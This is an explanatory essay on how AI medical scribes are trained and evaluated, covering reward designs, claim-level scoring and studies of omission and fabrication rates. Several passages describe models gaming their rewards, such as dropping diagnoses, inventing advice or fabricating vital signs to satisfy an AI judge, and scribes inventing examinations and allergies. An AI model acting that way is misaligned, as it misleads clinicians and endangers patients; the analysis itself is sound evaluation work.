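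This reward works badly for patients whose doctors are right to wait. Some men with slow-growing prostate cancer need only regular checks, and a frail patient may refuse treatment for a serious illness. For a patient with two low eGFR results and a plan to watch her kidneys, the correct note has *n* = 1. The model will leave out the diagnosis if doing so lowers *Q* by less than λ. The next doctor might then prescribe ibuprofen, which can damage weak kidneys.

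The model could also keep the diagnosis and add a treatment to the note. Writing "advised to avoid ibuprofen" might bring *n* back to zero, even if the doctor never gave that advice. If the scribe prompts the doctor during the visit, the doctor might order something unnecessary to support the diagnosis, and the payer would be billed for both.

A reward based on clinical validity holds up better:

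*R* = *Q* − *au* − *bm*

Here *u* is the number of diagnoses in the draft that fail accepted criteria, and *m* is the number missing from the draft that meet the criteria and affected the visit. The weights *a* and *b* are the penalties for each kind of error. The developer needs dated test results to calculate either number. In the invented visit, "chronic kidney disease" gives *u* = 1. If the record also held a result of 54 from four months earlier, the same diagnosis would give *u* = 0, and leaving it out would give *m* = 1.

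An insurer paying the doctor's claims has a financial reason to want a high *a* and none to want *b* above zero. With *b* at zero, the model can avoid the penalty by naming hardly any diagnoses. The same company's Medicare Advantage business profits from a high *b* and has little reason to care about *a* unless auditors are likely to catch the errors. The company could therefore want opposite weights for two patients at the same practice.

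Doctors who expect a hostile reader also write differently. Physicians Practice recommends "tight, specific notes" as a defence against software that it says never reads them. In *CIGNA E/M Policy Change*, the coding consultancy KZA advises doctors who bill by time to itemise that time and offers a sample sentence that accounts for 45 minutes of history-taking, examination, reading and counselling. A scribe could put a sentence like that in every note, though the next clinician would have to read past it. The recording would show how long the conversation lasted but not how long the doctor spent reading test results afterwards, so the scribe would have to prompt the doctor for that figure or guess it.

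A payer checking the claim for the woman with diabetes would want the note to include "eGFR 55, repeat", because anybody can verify it and it supports no extra diagnosis. The skipped tablets might also matter to the bill. If the doctor reasonably bills level 4 because working out an affordable treatment took some judgement, a claim that lists only type 2 diabetes may look too simple for that level. The line about cost would help to justify the level, but only if somebody at the insurer reads the note.

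No charge depends on the widow's drinking, so leaving it out of the note would cost the payer nothing. Her privacy would be less secure if payers could check the audio. Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare recordings with signed notes, and if insurers carried them out, an auditor could hear what she had asked her doctor not to write down. If the note did mention her drinking, a Medicare Advantage plan could take an interest in it seven years later, because Medicare pays plans more for members with some alcohol disorders.

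## The view that the note should record the visit faithfully, whoever reads it

Jinoos Yazdany, chief of rheumatology at San Francisco General Hospital, describes a patient who had serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They decided to stop the drug, but the scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus". That error is bad for every reader. The next doctor might renew the prescription, the patient might see the note on the portal and start taking tacrolimus again, and the insurer might pay for it.

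People who want the note to be a faithful record would check every sentence against the conversation and the patient's record before considering what readers prefer. Whether a doctor stopped a drug doesn't depend on who is asking, so no reader's preference should affect the answer. The developer should reward the model for statements that these sources support. If readers need different things, software can write each of them a separate document from the same record.

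This test would catch many of the faults that the other rewards encourage. A note would fail it for including an examination that nobody performed, a false line about consent, a diagnosis of kidney disease based on one eGFR, or advice about ibuprofen that the doctor never gave, because none of these faithfully records the visit. People with opposing interests can also apply the test. A hospital and an insurer can both check whether there was a second eGFR, even if they never agree on what the visit is worth.

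### Splitting a note into claims

A single score for a whole note gives little indication of what to fix, because a note can be right about most things and wrong about one. Claim-level scoring splits the note into separate claims and looks for support for each one in the transcript. The evaluator, usually another language model, would split "skips tablets because of cost; repeat eGFR" into three claims: the patient skips tablets, the reason is cost, and the doctor plans another test. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the transcript supports.

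Precision can't detect omissions, so the evaluator also needs a list of the important facts from the visit. Recall is the share of those facts that the note covers.

In *DocLens*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) scored drafts in roughly this way, but compared each one with a note that a person had written. They assumed that this reference note contained only information worth having. A true but trivial claim therefore counted against the draft if the person had left it out, so precision measured conciseness as well as accuracy.

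### Oracle's claim-based reward

Oracle Health, which sells record software to hospitals, turned these measures into a training signal. Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, dropped the human-written note and treated the dialogue as the only source of truth. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted a list of reference claims from each dialogue, and the team stored the lists for reuse. The model in training then wrote three notes for each dialogue. GPT-4o split each note into claims, and the evaluator calculated

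reward = 10 × 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

where *P* is precision and *R* is recall. The fraction is again the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two.

The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the three notes. If their rewards are 7, 8 and 9, the average is 8, so training makes the third note more likely and the first less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average. The developer doesn't need a separate reward model or clinicians to label drafts.

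The team also tried setting the reward to zero whenever F1 fell below 0.6. The model then reached about the same score in two passes through the data instead of three. But if all three notes for a visit fall below the threshold, they all earn zero and the model learns nothing from that visit, so with this variant it could fail to learn from the hardest conversations.

The team trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 80% of 1,000 dialogues and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on ACI-Bench, a public set of doctor–patient conversations that it hadn't trained on.

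| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out dialogues, before training | 0.844 | 0.646 | 0.732 |
| Held-out dialogues, after training | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.782 |
| ACI-Bench, before training | 0.886 | 0.652 | 0.753 |
| ACI-Bench, after training | 0.908 | 0.697 | 0.788 |

Both measures improved on both tests, though the trained model still left out about 30% of the reference facts. GPT-4o supplied both the reward and the test scores, so some of the gain could come from learning to score well with GPT-4o. No clinician judged the notes. The team used GPT-5 to compare notes from before and after training, and it favored the later ones for completeness and brevity. Its judgments on factuality were about evenly split, although the paper's abstract reports a preference for the later notes there too.

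Using the dialogue as the only source of truth also has a drawback. If the doctor reads an old eGFR of 54 on the screen without saying it aloud, the reward counts any mention of it in the note as an unsupported claim. The change from Xie and colleagues' method also removes the penalty for padding, since any true remark from the conversation now counts as a supported claim. GPT-5's preference on brevity suggests that Llama didn't exploit this, at least in such a short training run.

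Jhaveri and colleagues expect larger gains on messier, real conversations. In *ASCRIBE*, Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026) tried a version of the Oracle reward on real outpatient visits in Thailand, using Gemma, a small Google model. Coverage of the reference facts rose from 38.4% to 61.4%, a much bigger gain than Oracle's, while the share of supported statements fell slightly, from 84.7% to 83.5%. These scores also come from the measures used as the reward, but they suggest that training mostly taught the model to include more. Even if the share of supported statements stays the same, longer notes can contain more errors. At 85%, a note with 20 statements has three unsupported ones and a note with 40 has six.

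Those results came from transcripts that people had typed. When Kalavantavanich and colleagues switched to speech recognition on a second set of 44 visits, the share of supported statements from models trained with the Oracle reward fell from 87–88% to 65–70%.

### When the less accurate note scores higher

Under F1, broader coverage can offset invented statements. Suppose a visit contains 20 important facts. Note A makes 16 claims, all supported, and covers 14 of the facts. Note B makes 24 claims, 22 of them supported, and covers 18 of the facts.

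| Note | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16/16 = 1.00 | 14/20 = 0.70 | 0.82 |
| B | 22/24 = 0.92 | 18/20 = 0.90 | 0.91 |

B gets the higher reward despite its two unsupported statements, and that may be right. If B's extra facts include a penicillin allergy and its mistakes are about which knee started hurting first, most doctors would choose B. But if one of the mistakes is "Continue tacrolimus", nobody should choose B. F1 can't distinguish these cases because it gives every claim equal weight.

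A developer who worries more about invention can give precision a weight α:

*F* = 1/(α/*P* + (1 − α)/*R*)

When α is 1/2, this is F1. Note A scores higher than B only when α is above about 0.78, so precision has to count for more than three times as much as recall. The transcript doesn't determine α, which depends on how much harm an omission does compared with a fabrication, and to whom. The readers may disagree about that.

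Rewarding a model for completeness alone is riskier. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), several of them from Abridge, trained a small model to satisfy an AI judge of completeness. The judge gave credit for vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and it overrated notes that contained invented ones. Before training, the team tried to correct the judge by having a stronger model rewrite the judge's instructions using eight scored sample notes. After training, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs still rose from 1.6% to 19.8%.

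The correction probably failed because the fault was too rare to show up in the sample. If 1.6% of ordinary notes have it, a sample of eight has only about a 12% chance of including at least one. Dandapanthula and colleagues then chose eight from the notes a model would write after training on the uncorrected judge, giving extra weight to unusual ones. With that sample, the share after training was 1.0%. Another model, not a physician, scored the samples and the results. Even so, the experiment is a good argument for including precision in the reward, and for looking for errors in the notes that training would encourage rather than in typical ones.

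### Who lists the important facts

Precision limits what a note may say, but it doesn't determine what the note should include. A note that consisted only of "eGFR 55" would have perfect precision. Recall measures whether a note includes the important facts, but it requires a list of those facts, which already reflects somebody's priorities. In Oracle's system, GPT-4o writes the list. Jhaveri and colleagues say that developers could reweight the claims for "billing completeness", among other preferences, so the same method could serve the view it is supposed to replace.

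Kalavantavanich and colleagues make the priorities unusually explicit by defining, with physicians, six levels of importance. Facts that affect the diagnosis come first, then facts that affect treatment, then facts that clinical standards require in any case, such as alcohol history. The lowest level, "irrelevant", includes administrative details and physicians' explanations. On this scale the widow's drinking ranks near the top, while the doctor's explanation of what the kidney number means, which may be the part she would most like to have in writing, ranks at the bottom.

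Including everything wouldn't avoid the choice either. A complete record of the visit would include the widow's request as well as her drinking, and "patient asked us not to record that she drinks more" would be accurate but would disclose what she asked to keep out. Longer notes also take longer to use. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated AI summaries of simulated records as better at avoiding omissions, but they agreed in only 40.5% of responses that the AI summaries had nothing superfluous, compared with 91.9% for summaries by clinicians.

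A developer could instead learn what matters from old records. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 hospital stays at an academic medical centre. A language model labelled each sentence in the patients' notes by whether the doctor's final summary reflected it. The team trained a smaller model to predict those labels, so that it could flag sentences a doctor would probably have covered but an AI draft didn't. Two clinicians reviewed 250 of the flagged omissions. At least one clinician judged 56.4% of these clinically meaningful, and both agreed on 28.4%. The figures were much lower, at 33.2% and 6.8%, when a language model judged importance directly. But the two clinicians agreed on only about half of the omissions that either of them confirmed.

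A detector trained on doctors' choices also learns to overlook what they miss. For example, if doctors rarely mention the price of tablets in their summaries, the detector will rarely flag it as missing. *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026) likewise warns that physicians' summaries can leave out useful facts and include facts the model had no way of knowing.

Deciding whether a claim is supported takes judgement too. In *VeriFact* (2025), clinicians checked single claims from AI-written summaries against patients' records and agreed on 88.5% of them. Among claims that at least one clinician had marked as unsupported, agreement was 34.0%. Part of that drop occurs because the second figure excludes the easy cases, where every clinician found support. But some claims are debatable. One clinician might accept "mildly reduced kidney function" based on a single eGFR of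 55, while another would want a second test.

Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan made the broader argument in a 2024 viewpoint in JAMA, a leading medical journal. The University of Maryland School of Medicine, where Goodman and Morgan work, quotes their complaint that AI clinical summaries had no general standard except to be "consistently accurate and concise". Many different summaries can meet that standard. According to EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*, Goodman gave ChatGPT-4 the same hospital documents and prompt several times, and the summaries differed in which conditions they listed and which parts of the history they stressed. Summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions also changed depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or pneumonia.

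Goodman and her co-authors argue in their viewpoint, quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024), that "summary length, organization, and tone could all nudge clinician interpretations". A claim-level evaluator would miss this if every sentence were true. It might also understate the importance of a small error. In one of their examples, an X-ray report mentioned chills and a cough, and the summary added "fever". That is one unsupported claim, but together with the other symptoms it suggests pneumonia. They wanted summarising tools tested clinically before general release, and standards written with help from people outside the big technology companies. ChatGPT-4 is an old model now, but greater accuracy wouldn't determine which of several accurate summaries to write.

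### Separate documents from one record

The best reply to the selection problem is to let each reader have a different list. For reader *k*, the developer could use

*R*ₖ = 2*P*ₖ*C*ₖ/(*P*ₖ + *C*ₖ)

where *P*ₖ is the share of claims in that reader's document that the common record supports, and *C*ₖ is the share of the facts on that reader's list that the document covers. The test of truth stays the same for everyone. The clinical document can then contain "eGFR 55, repeat", the patient's can explain the result in plain words, and the billing document can list the abnormal test without claiming chronic kidney disease. Nobody has to squeeze all three into one paragraph.

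A document for the patient needs more than what was said in the visit, though. "Doctors treat an eGFR under 60 as reduced" is true and useful even if nobody said it during the visit. *G-CARL* (2026) addresses this in a system that explains medical reports to patients. Its reward checks claims against textbooks, drug labels and clinical guidelines, and separately checks the explanation against a list of points it should cover. A model drafts that list and clinicians guide its refinement. The list might be different if patients helped to write it.

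Separate documents help much more with wording than with keeping secrets. The widow and her daughter can still open the clinical note on the portal. If the next doctor's list includes alcohol, the sentence she objected to is still in her record, even if her own summary is tactful.

The documents can also contradict one another. Suppose the software drafts them all at once and includes an instruction to continue tacrolimus in each. If the doctor corrects only the clinical note, the patient's instructions will still list the drug. To prevent this, the correction has to change the common record, and the software has to rewrite every document that depends on it. Somebody then has to check the new versions, which uses up some of the time the scribe saved. Omissions are harder to catch. A clinical note with the entry "eGFR 55, repeat" and a patient summary with the line "your other results were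 normal" could both be accurate, yet leave the doctor and the patient with different ideas of what to do next.

### Links to the recording, and how long to keep it

A shared record is useful only if people can check it. Xie and colleagues had models cite the lines of dialogue behind each sentence, then checked whether the cited lines together supported it. They also checked each citation, which passed if it supported the sentence alone or if the other citations didn't support the sentence without it, so a model couldn't score well by citing the whole conversation. A scribe could turn such citations into links. If it wrote "continue tacrolimus" when the doctor had said to stop it, she could click on the phrase and hear what she had said.

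Links to the source make a note's sentences quicker to check, but a fact the note omits has no link to follow. The links may not save much time overall. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* tested summaries for chart review and found no statistically significant time saving for physicians. Some physicians ignored the summaries entirely after noticing what they considered minor inaccuracies, although all said they would probably use the tool in practice.

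The links should lead to the audio as well as the transcript. If the speech recognition drops the "dis" from "discontinue tacrolimus", a note to continue the drug will match the transcript, and a reader can catch the mistake only by listening to the audio.

Hospitals often don't keep the material that such links would need. *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025) reports that most US institutions delete transcripts once the note is final, mainly for fear of malpractice suits, and that many never receive the audio. It bases this on conversations among colleagues and in professional networks, because hospitals haven't published their policies. NHS England's guidance also favours deletion once a clinician has verified the summary, but for privacy reasons. It allows exceptions with a clear justification, such as monitoring the tool, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance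 on safe use of ambient scribes*.

*The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* points out that deleting the patient's own words can erase her account of her illness, while keeping them creates a legal risk if the transcript and the signed note differ. On the faithful-record view, that risk is an odd reason to delete them, because anyone checking the note would want to find such differences. The privacy argument for deletion is stronger. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* notes that recordings also capture details about relatives and friends who never agreed to this. The paper calls for policies that specify which version is the official record.

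Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, propose a compromise. The hospital would keep the audio, with restricted access, until the clinician has validated the transcript or for a short fixed period of quality checks, and then delete it. Auditors could keep using transcripts with the patients' identities removed. This would give a hospital time to find the tacrolimus error if somebody checked that visit. It would be less help to a patient who disputed the note a year later, after the audio had been deleted.

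## How often drafts omit or invent, and who is harmed

Published error rates for AI scribes range from about 1.5% to 97%. In a study with ties to a vendor, 50 doctors annotated 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found fabrications in 1.47% of them. In *One note in three*, a lenient AI reviewer found something to correct in 96.5% of a sample of notes. Both figures could be right, because the first is a share of sentences and the second a share of notes, and the reviewers used very different standards for what needed correcting. Both also describe drafts that clinicians had not yet had a chance to correct.

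### Three scribes and the same 142 visits

*One note in three* is the newest of the evaluations. The researchers, who tested no product of their own, ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations. Fifty-seven were UK primary care recordings in which real clinicians saw actors, 45 came from ACI-Bench, the public set that Oracle also used, and the team wrote the other 40. One product wrote two versions of each note, for a total of 565 notes. The team captured 121 of them in June 2026 and the rest between 9 and 11 August. It had no version numbers for the products, so only these dates identify what it tested.

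Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched every note twelve times, usually for one kind of error at a time, and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It rated 5,898 important enough to check. Two reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were told to reject any finding they could defensibly argue against, and a third model settled disagreements. The 618 remaining findings came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of those searched (95% interval 27.0 to 35.6). They represent about 265 separate errors, because different searches often found the same one.

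Some of these errors could seriously harm patients. One doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. When one patient's name was inaudible, a scribe called the patient Gemzar, a brand of chemotherapy.

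The test was a little unfair to the scribes on names and dates, because none of them had a patient record. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. Rates for individual products ranged from 21.3% to 42.3%, but the product with the lowest rate used transcripts while the other two used audio, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

The example of the thumb splint, which a doctor proposed and immediately withdrew, also comes from this census. It accounts for 11 of the 618 findings, all in notes that two of the products wrote about that one visit. These findings show that a scribe can record a retracted treatment as given, but not that this happens often. Kuhn does list keeping a statement after it has been corrected among the faults that clinicians should expect from a scribe.

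Clinicians who checked samples of the findings mostly agreed with them. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21, and a clinician outside the study upheld all 12 in a separate sample. But the team had also mixed in 13 important candidate errors that the AI reviewers had rejected, and the clinicians thought those were real errors too. Either the strict AI reviewers rejected many real errors, or clinicians who are asked to check a list of suspected errors tend to agree that they are errors.

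### One instruction, eight times as many errors

The researchers then measured how much their result depended on telling the reviewers to be strict. They took 115 of the notes, with 1,295 suspected errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review the same notes and transcripts again under a different instruction. Under the strict instruction, it had confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors. When told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable, it confirmed 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

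Changing the reviewer also affected the results, though less. With the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 confirmed 17.8% of the suspected errors and flagged 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many as Claude Opus 5.

*One note in three* cites a similar result from a vendor's own research team. When that team stopped counting reasonable clinical inferences as unsupported, the rate of flagged errors on the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. If a draft describes the woman who skips tablets as "under financial strain" and she never said so, the description is an error under the stricter rule but could count as a reasonable inference under the looser one.

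If one vendor reports an error rate of 9% and another reports 35%, a buyer can't tell which scribe is better without seeing the instructions used to measure each rate. NHS England's guidance requires organisations that adopt a scribe to get the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but it sets no standard for measuring that rate.

### Scribes compared with clinicians

A hospital deciding whether to use an AI scribe also needs to know how good its notes would be without one. Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for US veterans, published the largest comparison of AI and clinician notes in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from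 recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

The raters used a modified version of the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which gives up to five points for each of ten qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness and freedom from hallucination. The clinicians' notes scored higher than the scribes' on all ten qualities and in all five cases. Federal Practitioner reports that the gap was largest for a patient with acute low back pain, where the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the scribes' averaged 20.3. The gap was also wider in visits with background noise or a medical mask. The study can't show whether some of the 11 scribes did well, because the researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting results for particular vendors.

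PDQI-9 scores depend a lot on who gives them. *One note in three* cites a study of 220 emergency department notes in which the correlation between two raters' scores was only 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This is a good reason to distrust small differences. But the VHA raters were blinded, and NEJM Clinician reports that six of them scored each note. Random disagreement among them would be unlikely to put the clinicians ahead in every case.

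A more serious objection to the VHA result is that the clinicians wrote from a recording, outside a working clinic. Doctors with a full waiting room probably do worse. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an evaluation in an outpatient service, the scribe's notes averaged 37.06 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes for the same appointments averaged 34.6. The scribe did better on thoroughness and organisation and slightly worse on accuracy (4.67 out of 5, against 4.83). With only 18 pairs of notes, this is weak evidence against the VHA result, but it suggests that whether the scribe or the clinician writes the better note depends on how much time the clinician has.

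Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, found almost no difference in overall quality between notes written by Suki's AI scribe and by specialist physicians. The team, which included Suki employees, used recordings of 97 real visits from October 2024. The specialists, who hadn't been at the visits, wrote their notes from the recordings, and two blinded reviewers scored each note. The specialists' notes averaged 4.25 out of 5 and Suki's 4.20. Reviewers reported fabrications in 31% of Suki's notes and 20% of the specialists'.

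The second figure is surprisingly high for physicians who could replay the recording. It might mean that people invent things in a fifth of their notes, or that the reviewers used "hallucination" loosely. The visits also weren't typical, since only 126 of the 930 the team screened were free of identifying details and met its other conditions. One physician wrote all the reference notes for each specialty, so a single careless writer could have shifted the comparison.

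Palm and colleagues' reviewers rated the scribe's notes as less accurate and more long-winded than the physicians', but also more thorough and better organised, and they preferred the scribe's note more often, by 47% to 39%. Apparently many of them would accept some extra risk of fabrication in return for a fuller note. A coder might accept that risk too, for different reasons, but an insurer probably wouldn't.

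### How many of the errors are omissions

Four other evaluations sorted the errors in scribes' drafts by type. Only one, *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), used real visits. In it, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, rated 356 drafts of their own notes.

The other three studies used simulations. Anderson, Mohan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, played recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes and compared the notes with lists of key facts that two clinical experts wrote. Arko, Hudelson and Kumar compared four scribes' notes on two simulated visits with the transcripts. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned 11 real visits into scripts, which medical residents read aloud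 with a researcher playing the patient. The residents checked the 44 drafts from two products and found 127 errors, in 31 of the drafts (70%).

| Evaluation | When it tested the scribes | Who or what identified errors | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One note in three* | June and August 2026 | AI reviewers with a strict instruction | 23.1% of errors, in 15.4% of notes |
| Anderson and colleagues | December 2024 to February 2025 | Graders with a list of key facts | 76.3% of errors |
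| Arko and colleagues | 2025 or earlier | Comparison with the transcript | 71% of errors |
| Taylor and colleagues | July and August 2024 | The physician who saw the patient | In 18% of notes |
| Biro and colleagues | August 2024 or earlier | Residents who had read the script | 83% of errors for one product, 54% for the other |

The census's findings on omissions seem to conflict with those of other studies, but much of the difference comes from how strict its reviewers were. They confirmed 24.6% of suspected fabrications and only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can confirm a fabrication by searching the transcript and finding nothing there, but confirming an omission requires deciding that the missing fact belonged in the note. Reviewers told to reject anything arguable can nearly always argue that it didn't. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the reviewers had rejected ten because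 the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, even though a doctor who reads only the plan would still miss it.

The results of the census and the Davis study are much closer when both are expressed as the share of notes with an omission (15.4% and 18%, respectively). Omissions are probably the most common kind of error in scribes' drafts, but nobody knows by how much.

Automated checks tend to miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), by the same team as the census, tested whether language models could tell flawed notes from clean ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when something had been added or altered, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when something was missing. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helps somewhat. One version of this method caught 24.6% of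 the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean ones, while another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. A vendor that relies on an ordinary AI judge could therefore report very few omissions without having fixed any.

Vendors can also trade one kind of error for another by changing the length of the note. Of the four products that Arko and colleagues tested, the one with the shortest notes had the highest omission rate (24.4%), and the one with the longest had the highest addition rate (7.3%). Biro and colleagues similarly found that the product with fewer omissions put in more irrelevant or misplaced text, which made up 25% of its errors, compared with 6% for the other product.

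In Anderson and colleagues' test, the only free product wrote notes averaging 271 words and omitted or got wrong 46.1% of the key facts. The four commercial products' notes averaged 446 to 516 words and omitted or got wrong 16.7% to 23.3%. All five products got the same fact right only 35.8% of the time, so a hospital can't assume that results for one product will apply to another.

### Other reasons the rates differ

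Much of the spread in reported error rates comes from using different denominators. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication, and the chances are independent, a note of 20 sentences has about a 26% chance of containing at least one, and a note of 40 sentences has about a 45% chance. The scribe's vendor could advertise an accuracy of more than 98% per sentence while a quarter or more of the notes contained something false. The omission rate in that study, 3.45%, uses another denominator, the number of sentences in the transcript that the note should have covered.

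Judges also know different things about the visit. The physicians at Davis knew what they would have written, and the survey defined omissions by that standard. But they usually reviewed the draft from memory about four hours after the visit, so they may have forgotten some of the same details that the scribe left out. They had also volunteered to try the software early. Checking a draft against a list of key facts doesn't depend on memory, but the experts who wrote the list may include facts that a working doctor would choose to leave out. This may partly explain why Anderson and colleagues counted an average of 16.4 errors per visit, while Biro and colleagues' residents found 2.9 per draft.

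Simulated visits can be easier to document than real ones. A senior physician edited Biro and colleagues' scripts for clarity, and actors generally say aloud whatever the case requires. Real patients and doctors leave a lot unsaid. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a doctor described a visit with a patient who had metastatic cancer. They talked about weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure, but didn't mention the cancer because both already knew about it, so the note left it out.

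*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) separates facts that the model dropped from facts that were never in the recording. This matters for training because a reward based on the transcript can't teach a model to include something nobody said, though giving the model more information might help. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* tested a scribe on video of simulated interviews about patients' medicines, which gave it information missing from the audio. The scribe left out only 10 of 2,160 items, though it recorded another 36 incorrectly.

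Speech recognition seems to cause a fairly small share of the mistakes. The transcripts that Anderson and colleagues checked had an average of 13.9 errors each that could have affected the note, but only about a fifth of those, or two or three per note, reached it. The notes averaged more than 16 errors each, although that figure includes notes from the free product, which provided no transcript. The language model often corrected speech recognition errors but also introduced new ones.

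In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* (2026), Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues tested two products at a VHA centre in February 2025, using simulated visits made deliberately harder than ordinary ones with translators, family members and noisy interruptions. The 16 specialists gave the notes an average of 36.2 out of 50. Neurologists, who spend much of a visit talking, rated them highest, and cardiologists, who depend on earlier test results that weren't available to the scribes, rated them lowest. But with only four doctors in each specialty, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

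Several of these results also describe products from 2024, and Palm and colleagues called their October 2024 notes somewhat outdated when they published a year later. Newer scribes may well be more accurate, but we can't tell from the published rates because each team used a different method.

### What clinicians wrote without AI

Clinicians' own notes were often inaccurate before ambient scribes arrived. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues had observers follow nine trainee doctors through 180 visits in two emergency departments between 2016 and 2018. The doctors thought the study was about how they spent their time. The team then compared the doctors' notes with what the observers had seen and recorded.

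The doctors documented asking about symptoms in a median of 14 body systems per patient, such as the heart or the digestive system, but the recordings supported a median of five. Overall, the team confirmed 38.5% of the systems listed as discussed. Part of the gap came from a stock phrase that all other systems were negative, which the team counted as a claim to have asked about all 14. Without that phrase, the figure rose to 54.2%. For physical examinations, the team confirmed 53.2% of the systems for which the notes included a claim that an observer could check.

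A senior doctor also signed each note and could add findings, so some of the unconfirmed examinations may have taken place out of the observers' sight. But that wouldn't easily explain why they were concentrated in parts of the body unrelated to the patient's complaint. For patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, the observers couldn't confirm 27 of 33 examinations of the ears, nose and throat, compared with 3 of 55 examinations of the abdomen or genitals. The doctors seem to have examined what mattered and let a template fill in the rest. Human scribes, who helped with about half of the notes, made almost no difference.

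AI scribes may have learned the habit from notes like these. Medicare began tying payment to documentation in 1995, and for years the number of body systems covered in a note helped set the price of a visit. A scribe trained on such notes could easily write up an examination after a telephone call.

For *How accurate is the medical record?*, Saul Weiner, Shiyuan Wang and colleagues sent actors with hidden recorders to 36 physicians, who didn't know which patients were fake. The 105 notes contained 636 errors, and 90% of the notes had at least one. In 181 cases the physician recorded something that never took place, and in the other 455 the physician left something out. Omissions were therefore about 72% of the errors, close to the share that Arko and colleagues found for AI scribes. Comparing the 90% with the census's 31.3% doesn't show that scribes are three times as reliable, because nobody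 put the physicians' notes through the census's strict review.

Other notes miss much of what patients bring up. Michael Weiner, Mindy Flanagan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, compared notes with video recordings of 49 visits to Veterans Health Administration primary care clinics. When a psychological or social issue came up, 92% of notes included it if the clinician had raised it, but 45% did if the patient had. Nearly half of the notes also contained information that the team couldn't find in the transcript.

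Conversations about alcohol are especially likely to go unrecorded. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a review of older studies, cites one in which the medical record showed 29% of the alcohol counselling that took place, compared with 83% of blood pressure measurements. The record included no counselling that hadn't happened. An AI scribe would presumably record more of these conversations, which would improve almost any measure of completeness. Some of the old gaps were oversights, but clinicians may have left others as a favour to patients like the widow.

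Copying is another problem in hospital notes. A 2010 study cited in *One note in three* found that between 54% and 78% of the text in successive hospital notes was duplicated. Copied text can be accurate, but copying also preserves mistakes. An AI scribe that drafts from the day's conversation should copy less, unless it also draws on old notes, as some newer ones do.

### Which reader each error hurts

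Omitting a symptom or an allergy mainly harms the patient's care. In Anderson and colleagues' simulations, two scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. The clinicians on the team thought only one error could kill someone. A doctor had decided to admit a patient with pneumonia and sepsis immediately and start an intravenous antibiotic, but in the free product's note, admission would be considered and antibiotics would start only if tests confirmed an infection. Nine of the 13 most dangerous errors involved omissions.

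The physicians at Davis, by contrast, rated the worst omission as a serious risk in 7 of the 64 notes that had one (11%), and the worst fabrication as a serious risk in 9 of 41 (22%). One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which the doctor hadn't proposed, and another wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes. These numbers are small, but they suggest that omissions are more common and that a fabrication is more likely to be dangerous. About 5% of all the drafts contained at least one error that the physician considered a serious risk if left uncorrected.

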